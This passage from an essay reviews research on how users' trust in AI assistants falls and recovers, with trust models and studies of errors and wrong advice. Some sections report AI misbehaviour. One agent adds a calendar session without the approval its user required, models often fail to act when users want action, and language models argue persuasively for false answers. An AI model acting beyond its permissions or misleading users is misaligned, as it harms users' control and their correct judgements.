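Suppose each rejection makes the programmer one percentage point less likely to read each of the next 50 suggestions, and she would accept 40% of those she read. With Cursor's rewards, each suggestion she reads is worth 0.15 on average, so a rejection causes a future loss of 50 × 0.01 × 0.15 = 0.075. Including that loss raises the threshold from 25% to about 30%. If the drop were five percentage points instead of one, the threshold would be about 45%. Good suggestions may also make her more likely to read later ones, which would increase b and lower the threshold, though trust may not rise and fall by equal amounts.

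Past rejections help predict the next one, so filters use them. Mozannar and colleagues note that a programmer who has rejected 30 suggestions in a row is unlikely to accept another. But this doesn't show that the earlier suggestions put her off, because she may be doing work that Copilot handles badly, in which case she would reject the next suggestion however carefully she read it.

Chitnis, Yang and Geramifard (2024), in *Sequential Decision-Making for Inline Text Autocomplete*, looked for the effect directly. Nine people typed 42 set sentences with and without word-completion suggestions. A wrong suggestion delayed the next keystroke by about 50 milliseconds and a correct one by about 9. People did not become less likely to accept suggestions as they saw more of them, or as they saw more wrong ones.

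When the researchers put these small delays into a simulation, the best threshold for typing speed was zero, which means always showing a suggestion. But they note that real users don't like suggestions to be always on, so users must care about more than speed. The experiment was also a weak test of how much attention programmers lose to suggestions. The participants already knew what they had to type, so they could judge a suggested word at a glance, and a short session with nine people can't show what happens after a month.

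A company could estimate d by randomly giving some developers a low threshold and others a high one for several weeks, then switching everyone to the same threshold. If those who had seen more poor suggestions then accepted fewer good ones, the difference would be the harm that the simple rule leaves out.

### False positives that were easy to ignore

If unwanted suggestions always drove people away, users should prefer an assistant with high precision. Kocielnik, Amershi and Bennett (2019), in *Will You Accept an Imperfect AI?*, expected this too, but found the opposite. Their assistant did much the same job as LookOut. It highlighted sentences in emails that seemed to ask for a meeting, and clicking on a highlight gave the user a quick way to add the meeting to her calendar. Each participant handled 20 emails with one of two versions. Both were right about half of the emails but made different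 kinds of errors:

| | Eager version | Cautious version |
|---|---|---|
| Requests correctly highlighted | 5 | 5 |
| Unneeded highlights | 8 | 2 |
| Requests missed | 2 | 8 |
| Precision | 38.5% | 71.4% |
| Average approval (1 to 7) | 5.65 | 5.12 |

The approval score combined five ratings, including whether people would use the assistant and whether they found it helpful or annoying. The difference was statistically significant among the 325 participants, who also thought the eager version was about 13 percentage points more accurate.

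Kocielnik and colleagues suggest that this was because people could ignore an unneeded highlight, while a missed request meant scheduling the meeting by hand. Horvitz's rule also favors the eager version whenever b is greater than c, because the total loss from errors is 8c + 2b for the eager version and 2c + 8b for the cautious one. The experiment did not vary how much effort an error took to fix, so this explanation remains a hypothesis.

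The two groups also had different amounts of work. Judging by the figures in the table, 7 of the 20 emails asked for a meeting in the eager version and 13 in the cautious one. People with the cautious version may have liked it less partly because they had more meetings to arrange. In ordinary use, changing an assistant's threshold wouldn't change how many requests arrive.

Before they began, some participants saw a slider with an explanation that they could choose more highlights and fewer missed requests, or fewer highlights and more missed requests. Among people with the cautious version, approval fell by an average of 0.17 points for those who saw only the slider and 0.81 for those who had no preparation. These groups had only 18 and 23 people. The assistant's errors were apparently fixed in advance, so the benefit may have come from feeling in control or from knowing that mistakes were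 likely.

The experiment suggests that d is small when suggestions are easy to ignore, at least over 20 emails. It measured approval, though, not whether people would keep looking at the highlights the following week. The unneeded highlights were also easy to understand. In "Yesterday's meeting was good", for example, people could tell from the word "meeting" what went wrong, much as drivers in the simulator could see what had set off an unneeded warning. Being easy to ignore may not be enough when suggestions keep appearing during demanding work, as the persistent assistant's one-line summaries did in *Need Help?*.

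## How trust falls and recovers over repeated use

Cursor's simplified reward leaves out the future loss from a bad suggestion, which depends on how far that suggestion lowers the user's trust and how long the effect lasts. A single questionnaire at the end of a study can't measure either, so some researchers measure trust or reliance after every interaction. Almost all of this work is about errors or ignored instructions, not irrelevant suggestions.

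### Trust as a running tally

A common model treats trust as a tally of good and bad experiences. If a is the total weight of the good ones and b the total weight of the bad ones, then

trust = a / (a + b)

Suppose the programmer starts with a = 8 and b = 2, which makes her trust 0.80. Each success adds 1 to a, and each failure adds 3 to b because failures usually affect people more than successes do. (These numbers are illustrative.) One failure cuts her trust to 8/13, or 0.62. It then takes 12 successes in a row to bring her trust back to 0.80, and the first raises it only to 0.64.

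The more she trusted the assistant, the longer recovery takes. To return to a trust level of t after one failure, she needs 3t / (1 − t) successes, which is 3 at a level of 0.50, 12 at 0.80 and 27 at 0.90. An assistant that is right 90% of the time averages nine successes for every failure. Her trust therefore settles at the level where nine successes make up for one failure, which is 0.75. For an assistant with reliability r, the formula is r / (r + 3(1 − r)):

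| Assistant's reliability | Settled trust if failures weigh the same as successes | Settled trust if failures weigh three times as much |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 0.70 | 0.44 |
| 80% | 0.80 | 0.57 |
| 90% | 0.90 | 0.75 |
| 99% | 0.99 | 0.97 |

The value 0.75 is too low as an estimate of how often the assistant is right, but it could be a reasonable measure of how willing she is to depend on the assistant if an error harms her more than a success helps her.

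The tally comes from Bayesian statistics. *On the Trust and Trust Modelling for the Future Fully-Connected Digital World* (2021) explains that the starting values of a and b can stand for the numbers of good and bad interactions someone expects before having any. In the standard version, each success adds 1 to a and each failure adds 1 to b. In *Modeling and Predicting Trust Dynamics in Human-Robot Teaming*, Guo and Yang (2020) let successes and failures add different amounts, which also vary from person to person. They fitted the model to data from 39 people who steered four simulated drones that looked for threats. The drones' alerts were right 70%, 80% or 90% of the time, and participants rated their trust after each of 100 trials.

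For most participants, failures weighed more than successes. Given a person's first ten ratings and every tenth one after that, the model predicted the remaining ratings with a typical error of 0.07 on a scale from 0 to 1. Two older models had errors of 0.10 and 0.14. Guo and Yang think their model did better partly because it gives each new experience less weight as experiences accumulate. With a = 80 and b = 20, for instance, a failure would lower the programmer's trust only from 0.80 to 0.78.

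Some people don't fit the model. Guo and Yang found "oscillators", whose trust swung widely, and "disbelievers", whose trust stayed low whatever the drones did. In *Toward quantifying trust dynamics* (2021), participants' trust after 40 trials depended on both the system's reliability and how readily they trusted automation in general.

With a different updating rule, trust can collapse instead of settling. Pelta, Verdegay and colleagues (2020), in *Trust dynamics and user attitudes on recommendation errors*, simulated 100 people whom an app advised either to go to a bar with room for 60 or to stay at home. Good advice raised a person's trust by one fixed amount, and bad advice lowered it by another. When the decrease was up to 1.4 times the increase, everyone came to trust the app fully in all 100 runs. At 1.5 times, this happened in 60 runs, and at 1.7 times or more it never happened. When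 the decrease was twice the increase, average trust mostly stayed below 0.3.

When the bar wasn't overcrowded, the advice was good for the 60 people told to go and bad for the 40 told to stay at home. The tipping point is therefore 60/40, or 1.5. Trust gains outweigh losses only if bad advice lowers trust by less than 1.5 times as much as good advice raises it. Under this rule, an assistant that was right 90% of the time would eventually win the programmer's full trust, even if failures weighed three times as much as successes. The simulation had no human participants, and the drone data favour the tally.

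Both rules assume that the user sees how every suggestion turns out. If the programmer opened only one suggestion in four, she would need about 48 good ones to notice 12 successes. Neither rule specifies how to count an irrelevant suggestion. If each of her five irrelevant suggestions counted as a full failure, her trust would drop from 0.80 to 0.32 before the useful sixth one. If each added only 1 to b, it would drop to 0.53. If she counted them as successes because they were correct, it would rise to 0.87. Researchers could estimate how much weight an irrelevant suggestion carries by having people rate their trust after each suggestion, as the drone operators did.

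### An agent that ignored its instructions

In *Foundations of Proactive Agents*, 30 students and professionals read four logs of an agent's simulated week and imagined they were its user. In one log, a language learner tells the agent always to ask before adding a review session to her calendar. The agent asks first on day 2, but on day 4 it adds a session without asking and then reports what it has done. The session is correct and doesn't clash with anything. In another log, the agent keeps asking when it should go ahead.

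The average change in trust, on a scale from 1 to 5, depended on what the agent had done before and what it did next:

| Agent's earlier behaviour | Agent's next behaviour | Change in trust |
|---|---|---|
| Followed the instruction | Followed it again | +0.17 |
| Followed the instruction | Departed from it | −1.86 |
| Departed from the instruction | Followed it | +1.27 |
| Departed from the instruction | Departed from it again | −0.44 |

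When the agent followed the instruction, departed from it once and then followed it again, average trust began at 4.43 and ended at 3.43. Yet participants rated the agent's final choice 4.71 out of 5 for appropriateness. One explained that "there is no guarantee it will not repeat the earlier behavior".

A lapse therefore reduced trust more than a return to good behaviour restored it, as the tally predicts. But a single good action restored about two-thirds of the trust lost in a lapse, much more than the 15% in the programmer's illustrative case above. Participants may have judged mainly the most recent action, and they only read about the lapses without experiencing the results. Because the log ended after one good action, the study doesn't show whether trust would have recovered completely after ten.

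Acting without permission seems to be a more serious mistake than asking unnecessarily. Participants also chose between an agent that followed the user's instruction but did slightly incomplete work and one that did complete work but ignored the instruction. They chose the incomplete work 68.3% of the time when the user had required approval, but only 15% of the time when the user had told the agent to go ahead. In the second case, they usually accepted an unnecessary question to get complete work. Repeated questions still damaged trust, and one participant wrote, "I stopped trusting it after it asked the user again twice".

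Because the study varied permission and timing, not relevance, the drop of 1.86 points is not an estimate of what an irrelevant suggestion costs.

In the scenarios about timing, participants accepted correct help 26.7% of the time when it competed with the user's current work. They accepted help that the agent prepared in idle hours 97.8% of the time, even though it needed correcting the next morning. These figures measure acceptance, not trust, and refusing the immediate help was often sensible. In one scenario, the immediate help would have used six of the ten points left in the user's daily AI allowance, and the user needed eight to finish a job application due that day. But even when immediate help caused no such conflict and took only ten minutes to review, participants preferred the idle hours in 64.4% of answers.

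The researchers also tested nine language models with simulated users who had a preferred intervention depth for each task. Claude Opus 5 did best, but it matched the user's preference only 52.4% of the time. The models often did too little. When the user wanted the agent to act, Opus 5 made no valid attempt in 46% of cases, compared with 77% across all the models. Even so, language models standing in for human raters gave Opus 5 an average trust score of 4.25 out of 5. A developer who relied on such ratings could miss lapses that would make real people trust the agent much less.

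### Five confident mistakes

The betting experiments in *A Diachronic Perspective on User Trust in AI under Uncertainty* tracked trust over many more interactions. For each of 60 questions, participants saw how confident an AI was in its answer, bet up to ten cents on that answer, and then learned whether it was correct. The questions had invented premises, so participants couldn't know the answers and had to rely on the AI's confidence.

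The simulated AI was normally right 70% of the time, with a confidence of 45% to 85% when it was right and 20% to 55% when it was wrong. A control group saw only these normal questions. A second group saw ten of them, then five wrong answers with a confidence of 70% to 100%, and then 45 more normal questions. The second group bet about 5 cents on average, compared with 7 in the control group, and judged 78% of answers correctly, compared with 89%. A third group saw five right answers with low confidence instead of the confident errors, and their bets fell less.

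The researchers then varied the number of confident errors:

| Confident errors | Average bet up to question 40 | Average bet on the last 20 questions | Correct judgements on the last 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.6 cents | 6.8 cents | 92% |
| 1 | 6.2 cents | 6.4 cents | 88% |
| 3 | 5.9 cents | 5.9 cents | 82% |
| 5 | 5.4 cents | 5.3 cents | 90% |
| 7 | 5.5 cents | 5.5 cents | 86% |
| 9 | 5.6 cents | 5.8 cents | 84% |

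One error had no statistically reliable effect on bets, but three lowered them. After five errors, bets were still low at the end of the session, even though the AI had behaved normally for dozens of questions. By then these participants were judging its answers almost as well as the control group, but they were still less willing to bet on their judgement. Participants could also bet that an answer was wrong, so a low bet meant they were unsure whether it was right, not that they expected the AI to fail. The sessions lasted about seven minutes on average, so the experiment can't show whether the caution would have continued until the next day.

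In a further experiment, participants saw both trivia and mathematics questions, but the AI's confident errors were all on one type. Bets on that type fell by about 0.9 cents, and bets on the other type fell by 0.5 cents. Participants became less trusting mainly on the type of question the AI had got wrong, but also to some extent on the other type.

If irrelevant suggestions work the same way, repeated offers to rename variables would reduce the programmer's trust in tidying suggestions more than her trust in bug fixes. But participants could see what type each question was before they bet. The programmer sees all her suggestions in the same kind of box, so she would have to start reading one to find out whether it was a bug fix. Labelling suggestions by type might help keep her distrust of tidying suggestions from spreading to bug fixes.

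### Do people give up on algorithms that make mistakes?

Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) found in *Algorithm Aversion* that people who have seen an algorithm make mistakes tend to avoid it, even when its mistakes are smaller than a person's. In their first study, 361 people predicted how well business students had done on their course. Some first saw 15 of a statistical model's predictions alongside the true results. Everyone then chose whether the model's predictions or their own would determine their bonus.

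People who had seen the model's predictions were less likely to choose it, even if they had seen it do better than they did. The model's predictions would have earned them an average of $1.78, compared with $1.38 for their own. On a scale from 1 to 5, confidence in the model averaged 3.04 among people who had seen no results and 2.49 among those who had seen only the model's. Seeing their own mistakes did not measurably reduce people's confidence in themselves. The same aversion appeared when people predicted airline passenger numbers, where their errors were almost twice as large as the model's, and when the alternative to the model was another participant's predictions.

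Some loss of confidence was reasonable. The model's estimates of students' class rank were off by an average of about 23 percentile points, which may have been worse than people expected from a model the instructions called sophisticated. But people were wrong to prefer their own predictions, which were off by about 27 points.

Later evidence suggests that seeing an algorithm's mistakes doesn't always put people off. Ahn, Almaatouq and colleagues (2024), in *Impact of Model Interpretability and Outcome Feedback on Trust in AI*, asked 1,511 people to estimate how likely speed-dating couples were to want a second date. Participants then saw an AI's estimate, which was right about 79% of the time, and could revise their own. Some participants learned the actual outcome after each couple, some saw which facts had influenced the AI's estimate, and others got both or neither.

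The researchers measured reliance by how far people moved towards the AI's estimate:

weight of advice = (first estimate − final estimate) / (first estimate − AI's estimate)

Someone who starts at 40%, sees an AI estimate of 80% and changes her answer to 60% has moved halfway, so her weight on the AI's estimate is 0.5. Outcome feedback raised reliance by about 0.3 standard deviations in both experiments, so seeing mistakes was not enough to drive participants away. Explanations had no robust effect. The AI's estimates were better than most people's, and feedback let participants see that.

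When following the AI made someone's estimate worse, they still relied on it less for the next couple of estimates, but only if they received feedback. Feedback also led to more extreme responses. The share of estimates that went past the AI's estimate rose from 8% to 21%, and the share that moved away from it rose from 3% to 7%. This helps explain why people's accuracy improved less than their reliance increased.

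The two sets of results may differ because participants had different choices. Dietvorst and colleagues made people use either the model's predictions or their own for all the predictions that counted, while participants in the dating study could follow the AI partway and decide again for each couple. A follow-up, *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2016), found that people will use an imperfect algorithm if they can modify its forecasts even slightly. Programmers can usually edit what an assistant proposes, which may make them more tolerant of its mistakes.

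### Early errors and late errors

In the tally, the order of successes and failures doesn't affect the final level of trust, although an early failure causes a larger immediate drop because the user has less experience to weigh against it.

People's trust ratings sometimes depend on when an AI makes a mistake. Freel, Pias and colleagues (2025), in *How Misclassification Severity and Timing Influence User Trust in AI Image Classification*, showed 364 people 14 images that an AI had classified as harmful or harmless. Participants played either military operators looking for security risks or moderators protecting children on social media. For most of them, the AI wrongly flagged one harmless image, which came first, last or at a random point. The mistake was either serious or minor, and a control group saw no mistakes.

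Afterwards, participants rated their trust from 1 to 5. Trust was lowest, at 2.72, when a serious mistake came last, compared with 3.35 when a minor mistake came last. In direct comparisons between groups, a late, serious mistake lowered trust by a statistically significant amount only in the military setting. One participant who had seen an early mistake said the AI went from "bad AI tool to surprisingly really good AI tool".

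However, Freel and colleagues asked about trust only once, at the end, so people who saw the mistake first had 13 correct classifications in which to regain trust, while those who saw it last had none. A late mistake may also have been fresher in their minds. The tally can account for this by giving older experiences less weight. If the programmer's a and b both shrink by 10% before each new result, one failure and 13 successes leave her trust at 0.88 when the failure comes first and 0.71 when it comes last. Without this reduction, her trust is 0.81 either way.

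Studies differ on whether early or late errors reduce trust more. A conference abstract from the Berlin University Alliance reports that people rated an AI as more trustworthy after an early error than after a late one, but the timing made no difference to how closely they followed its advice. By contrast, Indiana University's *Reducing Polarization through Generative AI* describes research in which early errors reduced trust more than late ones, even when the AI was accurate afterwards. Freel and colleagues cite robot experiments with similarly conflicting results.

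Early errors may do more harm outside the laboratory than these ratings suggest. Participants in the image study had to look at all 14 images, so those who saw an early mistake also saw the AI recover. But a programmer who gets five useless suggestions on her first morning can turn the assistant off before she sees any useful ones.

### Apologies, explanations and promises

An assistant can also try to repair trust by apologising for a mistake, explaining it, denying it or promising to do better. In the tally, a successful apology might reduce the weight of a failure from 3 to 2, so the programmer would need 8 successes instead of 12 to recover.

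Much of the evidence comes from experiments with robots. According to *WSM-Aware HRI* (2026), which summarises several of them, a robot can restore more trust by apologising and accepting blame than by denying fault, and a denial can be worse than saying nothing. Apologies, explanations and promises all work less well as failures accumulate. Trust also drops more sharply when a robot breaks a promise than it does after simpler attempts at repair.

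But accepting blame isn't always best. *When Robots Say No* (2025) describes an experiment on navigation in which the most effective explanation was that something outside the robot was at fault. It also cites a study of repeated failures in which no repair strategy fully restored trust, though the next failure may have come too soon for trust to recover.

Results for language models are less clear. In a 2025 study by PNNL, a US national laboratory, people rated their trust in a language model after each of its answers to trivia questions. Trust fell immediately after an error and then recovered far more slowly than people's ratings of how reliable the answers were. Trust recovered at the same rate with each of three repair strategies, but every participant received one of them, so the strategies may have helped equally or not at all. In *Who's Sorry Now* (2025), people generally preferred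 apologies that explained the mistake over routine or sympathetic ones, but they disagreed about what an AI should say after making something up. The study measured which apology people liked after a single mistake, not whether they trusted the AI again.

None of these experiments tested trust repair after irrelevant suggestions. If the assistant apologises for suggesting a new variable name, the programmer has one more irrelevant message to read. An explanation could be more useful if she can act on it. The assistant in *Need Help?* never received the task description, so it could truthfully have explained that it didn't know the goal and asked for it. If the assistant promised to stop suggesting new names, the programmer could easily check whether it kept the promise, so breaking it would damage her trust further.

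The most direct way to repair trust is to stop making irrelevant suggestions. But Pareek (2024) notes that greater accuracy often fails to restore trust fully and can help only if users notice the improvement. The programmer now closes every suggestion box unread, so the assistant would have to tell her about the improvement somewhere else.

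## Why people keep following wrong advice

A bad suggestion can lower a user's trust only if the user finds out it was bad. Participants in the betting experiments learned the correct answer after every question, but users of an AI assistant often don't. Someone who follows its career advice may wait months for a result, and even then can't tell how much the advice contributed.

In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Cameron Jones and colleagues compared people who received this kind of outcome feedback with people who didn't. Participants in their four experiments first answered 30 two-choice questions about physics, logic, probability and general facts, and rated their confidence in each answer. One question asked whether the water level in a pool rises or falls when someone drops a rock into it from a floating canoe (it falls). The students in the first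 two experiments got about half the answers right, no better than guessing.

Each participant then discussed five of the questions with an adviser by text message and answered them again. The adviser was usually a language model told to argue for a particular answer, true or false, as persuasively as it could. In the first four conversations it built up a record by arguing for the right answer every time, half the time or never. In the fifth it always disagreed with the participant, and the researchers recorded how often people switched to its answer as a measure of reliance. They asked about trust separately, at the end.

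### With and without the right answers

The 123 students in the first experiment learned the right answer after each conversation, while the 128 in the second did not. The students had been unsure about the fifth question.

| Adviser's record | Switched to its answer, with feedback | Switched to its answer, without feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Always right | 95% | 90% |
| Right half the time | 80% | 88% |
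| Never right | 61% | 89% |

When students got no feedback, the adviser's record made no difference. Feedback made them more cautious, but most still took the advice of an adviser that had just been wrong four times in a row.

The third experiment randomly assigned 420 students to receive feedback or not. This time, the adviser always argued for the wrong answer, and the fifth question was the one each student had answered correctly with the most confidence (95% on average), which made the students harder to persuade. Some students had no conversation and saw only a one-line hint that gave the adviser's answer without a reason.

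| | Feedback, always right before | Feedback, never right before | No feedback, always right before | No feedback, never right before |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation | 67% | 21% | 38% | 48% |
| One-line hint | 25% | 6% | 19% | 16% |

When students in conversations got feedback, they followed the adviser with a good record far more often than the one with a bad record. Without feedback, the adviser that had always been wrong persuaded slightly more of them (48% versus 38%), but this difference could easily be due to chance.

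Every switch in this table was a mistake, so the 67% is how often people gave up a correct answer when the adviser had a good record. It was reasonable to listen to an adviser that had been right four times out of four. But matching trust to an assistant's record mainly protects people from assistants that are often wrong, and does little against a rare error by a good one.

A source's good record made people more likely to follow its advice, with no reliable difference in the size of the effect between hints and conversations. People may learn whether a source tends to be right, while conversation separately adds persuasive force. Code suggestions usually come without an argument, so the figures for hints may be the better guide to how often programmers would follow them.

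### Reliance that starts high

Jones and colleagues conclude that trust in language models starts high and falls when people learn of errors. They found little sign that an assistant earns trust gradually by being right. In their fourth experiment, language models persuaded 83% of the people who disagreed with them in the first conversation, before the models had any track record. After four correct answers the figure was 90%, which was not a statistically reliable increase.

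In the tally described earlier, users start with a high a and a low b, so a new assistant can lose much more trust than it can gain. Its developers also can't count on new users to test it carefully before depending on it.

However, these figures measure persuasion, which may depend on the quality of the argument as much as on trust in the adviser. Some of that trust may also have come from using other chatbots, since 94% of those who talked to a language model in the fourth experiment recognised it as an AI. Trust also seemed to grow when feedback confirmed that the adviser was right. In the third experiment, the adviser with a perfect record persuaded 67% of students who had received feedback and 38% of those who hadn't. So an assistant may still earn trust by being right, provided its users find out that it was.

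The fourth experiment also compared language models with human advisers, who were other participants assigned an answer to defend. Everyone received feedback. Over all five conversations, people ended up agreeing with language models 83% of the time and with human advisers 65% of the time. In the final conversation, language models that had always been right persuaded 90% of people, and those that had been right half the time persuaded 55%. Human advisers with the same records persuaded 51% and 45%, so a perfect record made little difference for them.

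This may be because the human advisers argued badly even when they were right. They made false statements in 35% of the conversations where they defended a correct answer, compared with about 5% for language models. One claimed that Mount Everest is less than a mile tall. Jones and colleagues suggest that such explanations may have cancelled out the credit for being right. The human advisers weren't experts, so the comparison doesn't show that people would trust an AI more than a knowledgeable colleague.

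### What users can judge for themselves

People who received no feedback did notice some errors. In the first four conversations of the third experiment, the adviser persuaded 81% of the students it disagreed with when it argued for a right answer and 48% when it argued for a wrong one. Yet the students who had resisted its false claims were no more sceptical of it in the fifth conversation. Jones and colleagues suggest that these students were confident enough to keep their own answers, but not confident enough to conclude that the adviser was unreliable.

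People resisted false advice better when they were already sure of their answer. Across the experiments, language models were about equally persuasive with true and false claims when people had 50% confidence in their first answer. At 90% confidence, true claims were about 17 percentage points more persuasive. But people are probably least likely to ask about questions they already feel sure about. Their confidence was also a poor guide to whether they were right, because 45% of the answers they gave with at least 90% confidence were wrong.

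Irrelevant advice is easier to spot than wrong advice. The programmer can see at a glance that another offer to rename "t" is irrelevant, but she has to rerun an invoice to find out that a plausible rounding rule is wrong. Her trust may therefore depend more on how relevant the suggestions are than on how accurate they are.

This is an inference, since none of these experiments varied relevance. If it is right, irrelevant suggestions will lower trust whether or not users learn the outcomes, while plausible wrong ones will lower it mainly when users do. The four-group experiment proposed earlier could test this if half the programmers in each group also learned how each suggestion turned out. The inference would be wrong if, without feedback, wrong suggestions reduced trust as much as equally frequent irrelevant ones, or if irrelevant suggestions did little harm until someone else confirmed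 they were useless. The second result is quite possible, because the students who spotted false claims didn't hold them against the adviser.

If the inference is right, people should also lose trust when an error is obvious, even without feedback. Jones and colleagues cite an experiment by Yaniv and Kleinberger in which people guessed the years of historical events and learned to tell good advisers from bad ones without being told the answers. This may be because some bad guesses are obviously wrong. Someone who can't date the US constitution may still know that 1450 is far too early. When people choose between two answers, as in Jones's experiments, they have less information for judging the advice.

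### Mistakes on easy tasks

People can also recognise mistakes for themselves when the task is easy. In 2006, Madhavan, Wiegmann and Lacson published two experiments in which people looked for targets with the help of an automated aid. In one, the aid missed targets either on easy trials or on difficult ones. People who had seen it fail on easy trials trusted it less and disagreed with it more on the difficult trials, where they needed it most, and their overall performance was worse. The other experiment compared an aid that erred only on difficult trials with one that erred on both kinds. The pattern was the same, whether the errors were misses or false alarms.

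This fits the idea that people lose trust in an aid when they can see it fail. But they may also have reasoned that an aid that fails at an easy task must be worse at a hard one, which is usually true of people but often not of AI. To tell these explanations apart, researchers need to make errors on easy and hard tasks equally visible.

In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) came close to doing this. They showed 577 American adults ten attempts by an AI tool to draw diagrams from written requests. The tool failed one, three or five times, on either the simplest or the most complex diagrams. Participants saw every result next to the intended diagram, so they could recognise failures on simple and complex diagrams alike.

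Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool, which would earn them 50 cents if it drew the right diagram. The computer picked a random price, and anyone who had bid at least that much paid the price and used the tool. Under this rule, the best bid is exactly what the participant thinks the chance is worth. Average bids fell from 27 cents after one error to 24 after three and 21 after five. Participants who had seen errors on easy tasks bid 23 cents, and those who had seen errors on hard tasks bid 25, a difference that was not statistically significant.

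The experiment is evidence against a general rule that errors on easy tasks do more damage. It is compatible with the idea that visibility matters, because difficulty made little difference once people could see failures on both easy and hard tasks. But a null result is weak support, and the simple diagrams may not have seemed easy enough for a failure to be shocking. Participants did respond somewhat more negatively to errors on easy tasks in a questionnaire about how useful they expected AI to be.

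The bids also changed less than the tool's record would justify. If its success rate had stayed the same, the chance to use it would have been worth about 45 cents after one error in ten and 25 cents after five in ten. Bids dropped by only 6 cents, not 20. But participants had to write their own requests in this part, so their bids also depended on how well they expected to do that.

*Human Learning about AI* (2024) is the study that comes closest to testing irrelevant suggestions. It includes a field experiment with a chatbot that gave parenting advice. Among equally uninformative answers, those less like the answer a person would expect reduced trust and made people less likely to keep using the chatbot. Since the answers didn't differ in how informative they were, people must have been reacting to how reasonable they seemed. But an unreasonable answer isn't necessarily irrelevant, because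 it could address the parent's question and still be absurd.

### Finished work with a hidden error

If people overlook plausible errors, they could finish a task with an assistant and feel confident in invalid work. Ma, Koedinger and colleagues (2026) observed this in *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work*, a study of 20 designers, product managers, software engineers and data scientists at a large technology company. Each had 30 minutes and a coding agent to build a model predicting which employees would leave. The company had used the same task to assess job applicants, who had several days and no AI.

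As participants were told in the instructions, the data didn't record who had left, so they had to construct a substitute. The agent tended to construct a circular one. For instance, it might label everyone who worked long hours as likely to leave, then use working hours to predict who had that label. Such a model can appear more than 90% accurate without showing anything about who will leave. Of the 15 participants who produced a model, 11 made this mistake without noticing.

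People who delegated more to the agent completed more of the task but understood less of what they had produced. Participants' involvement correlated at −0.59 with the completeness of the work and at 0.73 with their understanding of it. Two designers handed in complete work but could not answer any of the questions about how it was built.

Ma and colleagues also report that people who delegated more were more likely to produce invalid work, but the evidence for this is weaker. Participants who left building the model to the agent earned 52% of the available points for validity, compared with 62% for those who steered it themselves. The researchers didn't test this difference statistically. Participants who steered also completed much less, which gave them fewer chances to make errors such as building a circular model.

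Participants who reported more trust in AI beforehand were more confident in the result (a correlation of 0.68), but their work was no more complete or valid. Distrust didn't protect people either. The most distrustful participant, a designer, kept reading the agent's output but said she "cannot really pick out issues", and her work got a low validity score.

Some participants checked the work, but only for things they could see. One asked the agent whether the prototype included everything in the instructions. It did, but the participant missed the circular model. Participants showed the same limitation in another exercise, without AI, in which they reviewed a flawed analysis of how employees used a software tool. Seventy percent noticed that the analysis wrongly left out people who didn't use the tool, but nobody noticed that the text treated a correlation of about −0.005, which is practically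 zero, as a real negative relationship. To catch that error, they had to compare the text with the numbers.

Ma and colleagues describe their findings as a source of hypotheses because they studied 20 people from one company doing one task. The agent's work was also relevant throughout, so the study supports only half of the inference, that people often miss plausible errors, and doesn't show how they would have reacted to irrelevant work.

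Users can also overlook irrelevance when they have to look for it. In *Human Trust in AI Search*, Li and Aral (2025) showed AI-generated search answers to 4,927 American adults. Participants trusted answers with reference links more than answers without them, and the increase was the same when the links were broken or the references invented. A reader has to click on a link to find out that it doesn't support the answer. Users can therefore trust an answer because it appears relevant, and an assistant that explains why each suggestion matters could gain trust even if its explanations are wrong.

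### When removing irrelevant suggestions does harm

If trust depends on the failures people notice, a filter that removes irrelevant suggestions can raise trust without making the remaining suggestions more accurate. Suppose an assistant makes 100 suggestions, of which 50 are good, 20 are wrong and 30 are irrelevant. The programmer notices 27 of the irrelevant suggestions but only 4 of the wrong ones. The company then adds a filter that removes everything irrelevant:

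| | Before the filter | After the filter |
|---|---|---|
| Suggestions shown | 100 | 70 |
| Failures she notices | 31 | 4 |
| Share that seem good to her | 69% | 94% |
| Share of relevant suggestions that are good | 71% | 71% |

Before the filter, she expected 69% of suggestions to be good, which happened to be about right for the relevant ones. After it, she expected 94%, though the relevant suggestions were no better than before.

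This isn't necessarily bad for her. Suppose her acceptance rate for relevant suggestions in which she sees no fault rises from 69% before the filter to 94% after it. She will then accept about 47 good suggestions instead of 35, and 15 wrong ones instead of 11, which is about three more good suggestions for each additional wrong one. The extra trust harms her overall only if accepting a wrong suggestion does more than about three times as much harm as accepting a good one does good. That is unlikely for a variable name, but quite possible for a tax calculation used on thousands of invoices.

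Wrong advice will do more harm if the programmer also checks less. In the chemical-plant experiments, students with more precise alarms acted without checking more often, and made more wrong decisions as a result. A programmer who rarely sees a bad suggestion may likewise stop rerunning invoices, and then she won't see the results that would have corrected her trust in the assistant.

A filter is safer where something else catches the errors, such as an automated test run after every change. It is also safer for users who have been rejecting good suggestions, because they have more to gain from greater trust. A company can check for harm by comparing how many wrong suggestions people accept before and after it introduces the filter. Trust ratings and acceptance rates would not reveal the problem, because both would rise even as users accepted more errors.

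## Assistants that respond to too much or too little trust

A filter treats all users alike, although some trust the assistant too much and others too little. With a measure of each user's trust, an assistant could give reasons to follow its advice when trust is too low and reasons to reconsider it when trust is too high. *Adjust for Trust* tested this idea with laypeople answering school science questions and doctors diagnosing invented patients from lists of symptoms.

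Each person worked through 30 problems, in three steps:

1. They chose an answer on their own.
2. They saw the AI's answer and its confidence, and gave a final answer.
3. They learned the correct answer and rated from 0 to 10 how much they trusted the AI to help them with the task.

The researchers simulated the AI by drawing its answers at random, so they could control how often it was right. One version was right 71% of the time and stated its confidence accurately. Another, which only laypeople used, was right 64% of the time and overstated its confidence. On their own, laypeople answered 67% of their questions correctly and doctors 74%.

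### A rating that predicts the next decision

When people disagreed with the AI on a problem, their trust rating after the previous problem predicted whether they would switch to its answer. Doctors accepted 26% of the AI's wrong diagnoses when their trust was high, compared with 8% when their trust was lower. They rejected 68% of its correct diagnoses when their trust was low, compared with 40% otherwise. The correlation between people's trust and how often they switched to the AI's answer ranged from 0.80 to 0.95 across tasks and versions of the AI.

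Patton's average correlation between trust and reliance was only 0.15, but the two figures aren't comparable. The researchers grouped all decisions made at the same trust level before calculating the correlation, which removes most of the variation between individual decisions. Grouping also combines decisions from different people. A few habitual doubters may have made most of the low-trust decisions, so the pattern could partly reflect differences between people rather than changes in one person's trust.

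### Arguments for and against the AI's answer

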